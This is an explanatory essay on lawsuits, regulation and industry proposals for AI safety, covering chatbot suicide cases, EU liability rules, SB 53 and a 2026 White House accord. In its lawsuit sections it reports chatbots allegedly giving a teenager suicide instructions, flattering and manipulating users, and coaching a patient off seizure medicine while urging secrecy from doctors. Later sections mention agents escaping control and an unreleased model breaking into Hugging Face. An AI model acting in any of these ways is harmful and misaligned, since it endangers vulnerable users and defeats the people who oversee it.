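In May 2025 the court allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, which meant only that the facts she alleged, if true, could support them. Whether the chatbot counted as a "product" remained open, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*.

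The lawsuit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide ended without a court deciding whether the app was defective or caused the death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and Judge Anne Conway dismissed the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026) reports that it was one of five cases the companies were settling.

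In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators were also asking questions by then, so the lawsuits may be only part of the reason. The change came about a year after the suit and well over a year after Sewell's death, so it is at best an example of liability prompting a repair rather than preventing a careless launch.

### Raine v. OpenAI

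Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August, alleging that the chatbot had given him detailed instructions and that OpenAI had put profit ahead of children's safety. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, and negligence, which does.

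The parents' safer alternative is technology that OpenAI already had. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. This is a strong reply to any claim that a block was impossible, but it doesn't settle whether a block would have been safer, since simply ending the conversation can be dangerous too. A design that stopped giving dangerous information and brought in a person would be easier to defend as an alternative.

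OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. If that is right, a safeguard worked some of the time, but it may still have been inadequate. OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. But that rule makes it harder for OpenAI to call such use unforeseeable, because the company had foreseen it when it wrote the rule. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

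Early in 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. *Raine* is now one of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which California's courts are handling together in San Francisco (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The families were still pursuing those cases on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

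### The suits that followed

Seven more lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 alleged that the company knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, Fortune (2025) reported. If any of these cases reaches trial, the evidence could show how much testing OpenAI cut and why, which outsiders have had to piece together from anonymous sources.

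In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to come off her seizure medicine and urged her to keep it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the parents' lawyers rely on OpenAI's rulebook for its models. The rulebook doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but it gives its guidance on medical advice lower authority. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. It had not yet answered in court.

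The alternative of banning all advice about medicines would deprive users of a lot of help, because more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. A rule against writing schedules for stopping prescribed drugs would deprive them of much less, and the parents' case looks stronger if the court considers that narrower design.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, after Florida did in June. They mainly claim that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing. A state doesn't have to wait for each injured person to sue, so these cases could raise the share of harm that OpenAI pays for.

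OpenAI disputes that product law applies at all, arguing in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In a comparable case in March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That verdict doesn't bind the courts hearing the chatbot cases, but it may affect how much companies are willing to pay to settle them.

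All these cases are about injuries to particular people. Damages work less well when a model helps a stranger attack a hospital, because the victims may never learn which model the attacker used, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Four nonprofits have sought a different remedy. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites the July escape of hundreds of OpenAI's agents and later reports of similar incidents at several companies. The plaintiffs still have to prove their case, but an order binding all five companies would have an advantage over damages because none of them would fall behind the other four by obeying it.

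### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software and AI systems as products. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so she doesn't need to propose a better design.

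Several of the rules suit AI products well:

- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. A company that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the damage once she shows that it is likely.
- A company remains responsible for faults that appear after release while it still controls the software, including a failure to supply needed safety updates.
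- A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a user can't claim for money she loses by following a chatbot's bad tax advice. A business can't claim for its own losses. A woman whose photograph a stranger has altered would have to show a medically recognised psychological injury to claim. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not apply to a hobbyist who publishes a dangerous model.

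A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The company's own ignorance of the defect isn't enough. A company that didn't test for sycophancy in 2025 would struggle to use this defence, because Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

It is not yet clear how courts will apply these rules to chatbots. National laws still have to put the directive into effect, and the products it covers are only now reaching the market. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU considered a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but abandoned it in early 2025.

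### What the law requires before release

Regulation can work before anyone is hurt. In the two-firm example, both firms should welcome a rule that forces them to test, since each earns more than if both rush. The main American and European rules differ a good deal in how much they ask for:

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it asks for | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or medical devices | Risk management, and tests against thresholds set beforehand | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
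| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluations, adversarial tests, risk reduction and cybersecurity | Since August 2025 |
| EU nudification ban | Anyone offering such an app in the EU | Keeping it off the market | Since 2 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties limited to those with over $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, and a report when a new model comes out | Since January 2026 |

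Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how the model's developer can comply with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter writes down in advance which risks it will accept, decides whether a model meets those criteria before releasing it, and reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. This is close to a release gate, except that the company chooses the thresholds. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still comply with the Act.

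Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million. If releasing early is worth €1 billion and the company expects a one in four chance of the full fine, the expected fine is €150 million, which won't stop it. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, which would take away the gain from being first.

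SB 53 relies more on publicity. It requires a large developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, so a delay like the three weeks between Gemini 2.5 Pro's release and its model card could now break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The law probably works mainly by making promises risky to break, since the state can penalise a company for ignoring its own framework.

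The EU's 2026 amendment loosened some rules and tightened others. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. It also added the ban on nudification apps, which covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material too. The ban came months after the Grok incident showed how quickly such images could spread. It has the advantage of targeting a specific abuse that a regulator can test for in a morning, whereas "adequate risk management" may take months to judge.

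China goes further in one respect by requiring certain generative AI services to undergo security assessments and file with the state, according to an opinion article in Observer. The writer suggests that the United States could learn from this, but acknowledges that Chinese regulators put much more weight on controlling content and maintaining social stability. A government that can stop dangerous launches can also use that power to block products it finds inconvenient.

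### Do such rules work?

One objection is that regulation favours large firms, because much of the paperwork costs the same whatever the firm's size. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. The objection is weaker against SB 53, which spares smaller companies most of its duties, and stronger against rules that apply to every provider. But exempting small companies is harder to justify when they can cause the same harm as large ones, as when a ten-person company makes a nudification app.

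Rules also lag behind the technology. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and some high-risk duties won't apply until more than four years later. Laws tied to a model's release also miss earlier harm, as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

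The third danger is that companies complete the required paperwork without becoming safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance allowed people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. They still want more documentation, provided it shows how a company dealt with a risk.

None of these objections shows that companies would do more without rules. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has recently published outside evaluations of its latest model, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of one of its models. Thorbecke partly credits debates abroad and China's plans for legislation, and thinks self-interest may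 achieve more than agreements between governments. But companies that expect a law soon have a self-interested reason to prepare for it.

### The race to the top and the plan for pacing

Anthropic's alternative to waiting for a law is what Amodei calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting competition for staff, customers and good publicity push other companies to copy it. He doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For this to work in the two-firm example, the reward for being careful would have to exceed the 30 that a firm gains by launching first.

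Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. A company could use the influence argument to justify almost any launch, because each new model also helps it set an example. The race to the top gives companies no reason to adopt a practice that staff and customers don't notice or care about.

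Amodei's autumn 2026 proposals therefore go beyond setting an example. The first essay has a three-step plan. Companies would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would together control the pace of AI development. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Amodei opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

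In November he outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself
- pacing of the most advanced models.

The speed limits and pacing address the race most directly, because they would restrict how fast a company could go even if it passed every test. They would also be the hardest to enforce. An inspector can check whether a company ran a test, but measuring how fast its models are improving, or how much of its research is done by AI, requires a metric that companies can't easily game. And a limit that binds only American companies gives foreign competitors time to catch up.

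### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

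Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator it likes. Anderson saw the same arrangement go wrong in software certification.

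The accord may still be useful. A board committee that has received a written warning will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know, and a court could treat the four layers as evidence of reasonable practice. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually become law. But all four layers concern checking, and none sets a level of risk at which a company must delay a release.

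### The antitrust suit

Eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and doesn't show that the companies had an agreement.

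American competition law punishes agreements to limit competition, and several executives expressing the same opinion in public isn't enough to prove one. Companies also have broad legal freedom to lobby together for legislation. A private promise to each other to delay their next models by three months would be much riskier legally, even if safety were the only motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that competition would lead to low bids and unsafe buildings.

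That rule exists for a good reason, since almost any cartel could claim to be protecting the public. But it also covers agreements that would help outsiders, such as one between the two firms to test their products. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could, for example, let companies share test methods and warnings about attacks, but not discuss prices or, unfortunately, the launch dates they are racing over.

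### Who gains if everyone slows down?

Critics suspect that leading American developers want rules because they are losing their commercial advantage. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Many of those open models are Chinese and cheaper to run. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, calls the timing of the proposals "very suspicious", and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

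Von Thun says that many of these views on safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke sees a mixture of safety concerns and commercial anxiety. Open weights do carry risks, and a rule can be a good idea even if a company benefits from it.

A limit on the most advanced models would hurt the leaders more than anyone, because a rival four months behind could catch up during a four-month pause. Export controls help the leaders by holding back Chinese competitors. Amodei wants both, and together they could slow the leaders without them losing their lead. He would say this is the aim, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who doesn't share that view has more reason to object to the export controls than to the limit on models.

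Von Thun would rather have public institutions write the rules, and points to the EU's AI Act. He also wants competition rules and interoperability requirements, which would make it easier for customers to switch to another company's agent. Easier switching would reduce the first-mover advantage and work against any company that supports safety rules mainly to keep its customers.

### Insurance, procurement and tax

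Insurance can turn a rare future loss into a yearly expense. If a company has a 1% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim, its insurer needs at least $5 million a year to cover it. If better testing halves the risk and the insurer can verify this, the company saves $2.5 million a year. According to Kierans and colleagues, nuclear insurers increasingly consider how well an operator manages risk, not only whether it follows the rules.

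Insurers have started to price some AI risks. Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that underperform since 2018. Other insurers are backing away, and in January 2026 optional exclusions for generative AI came into use in the standard policy wording that Verisk supplies to American insurers. An exclusion leaves the insured company with the whole risk, which might make it more careful, but the company then has no premium from which to judge how much a particular test would reduce that risk. There is little public evidence that an insurer has changed the design of a major AI product.

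Large customers can also refuse to buy a product until its maker shows that it is safe. US federal agencies, for example, generally cannot use a cloud service until it has a security authorisation. The government also required software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, but in January 2026 it withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for. Pressure from buyers works well for the pharmacy assistant, because a chain with 1,000 branches can demand the test results. It does little for people who use a free chatbot or who appear in photographs altered by an image editor.

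A government could also encourage safety by design through tax policy, for example with a credit for testing before release. If tests cost $10 million, a 20% credit would save the company $2 million. But delaying the launch often costs more than the engineers' salaries. If a three-month delay loses $100 million in sales, the credit covers less than 2% of the total cost. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary quality checks as safety work. A tax on harm would avoid that problem, but someone would have to measure the harm first. Tax credits for research are common, but there is no established example of one designed for AI safety.
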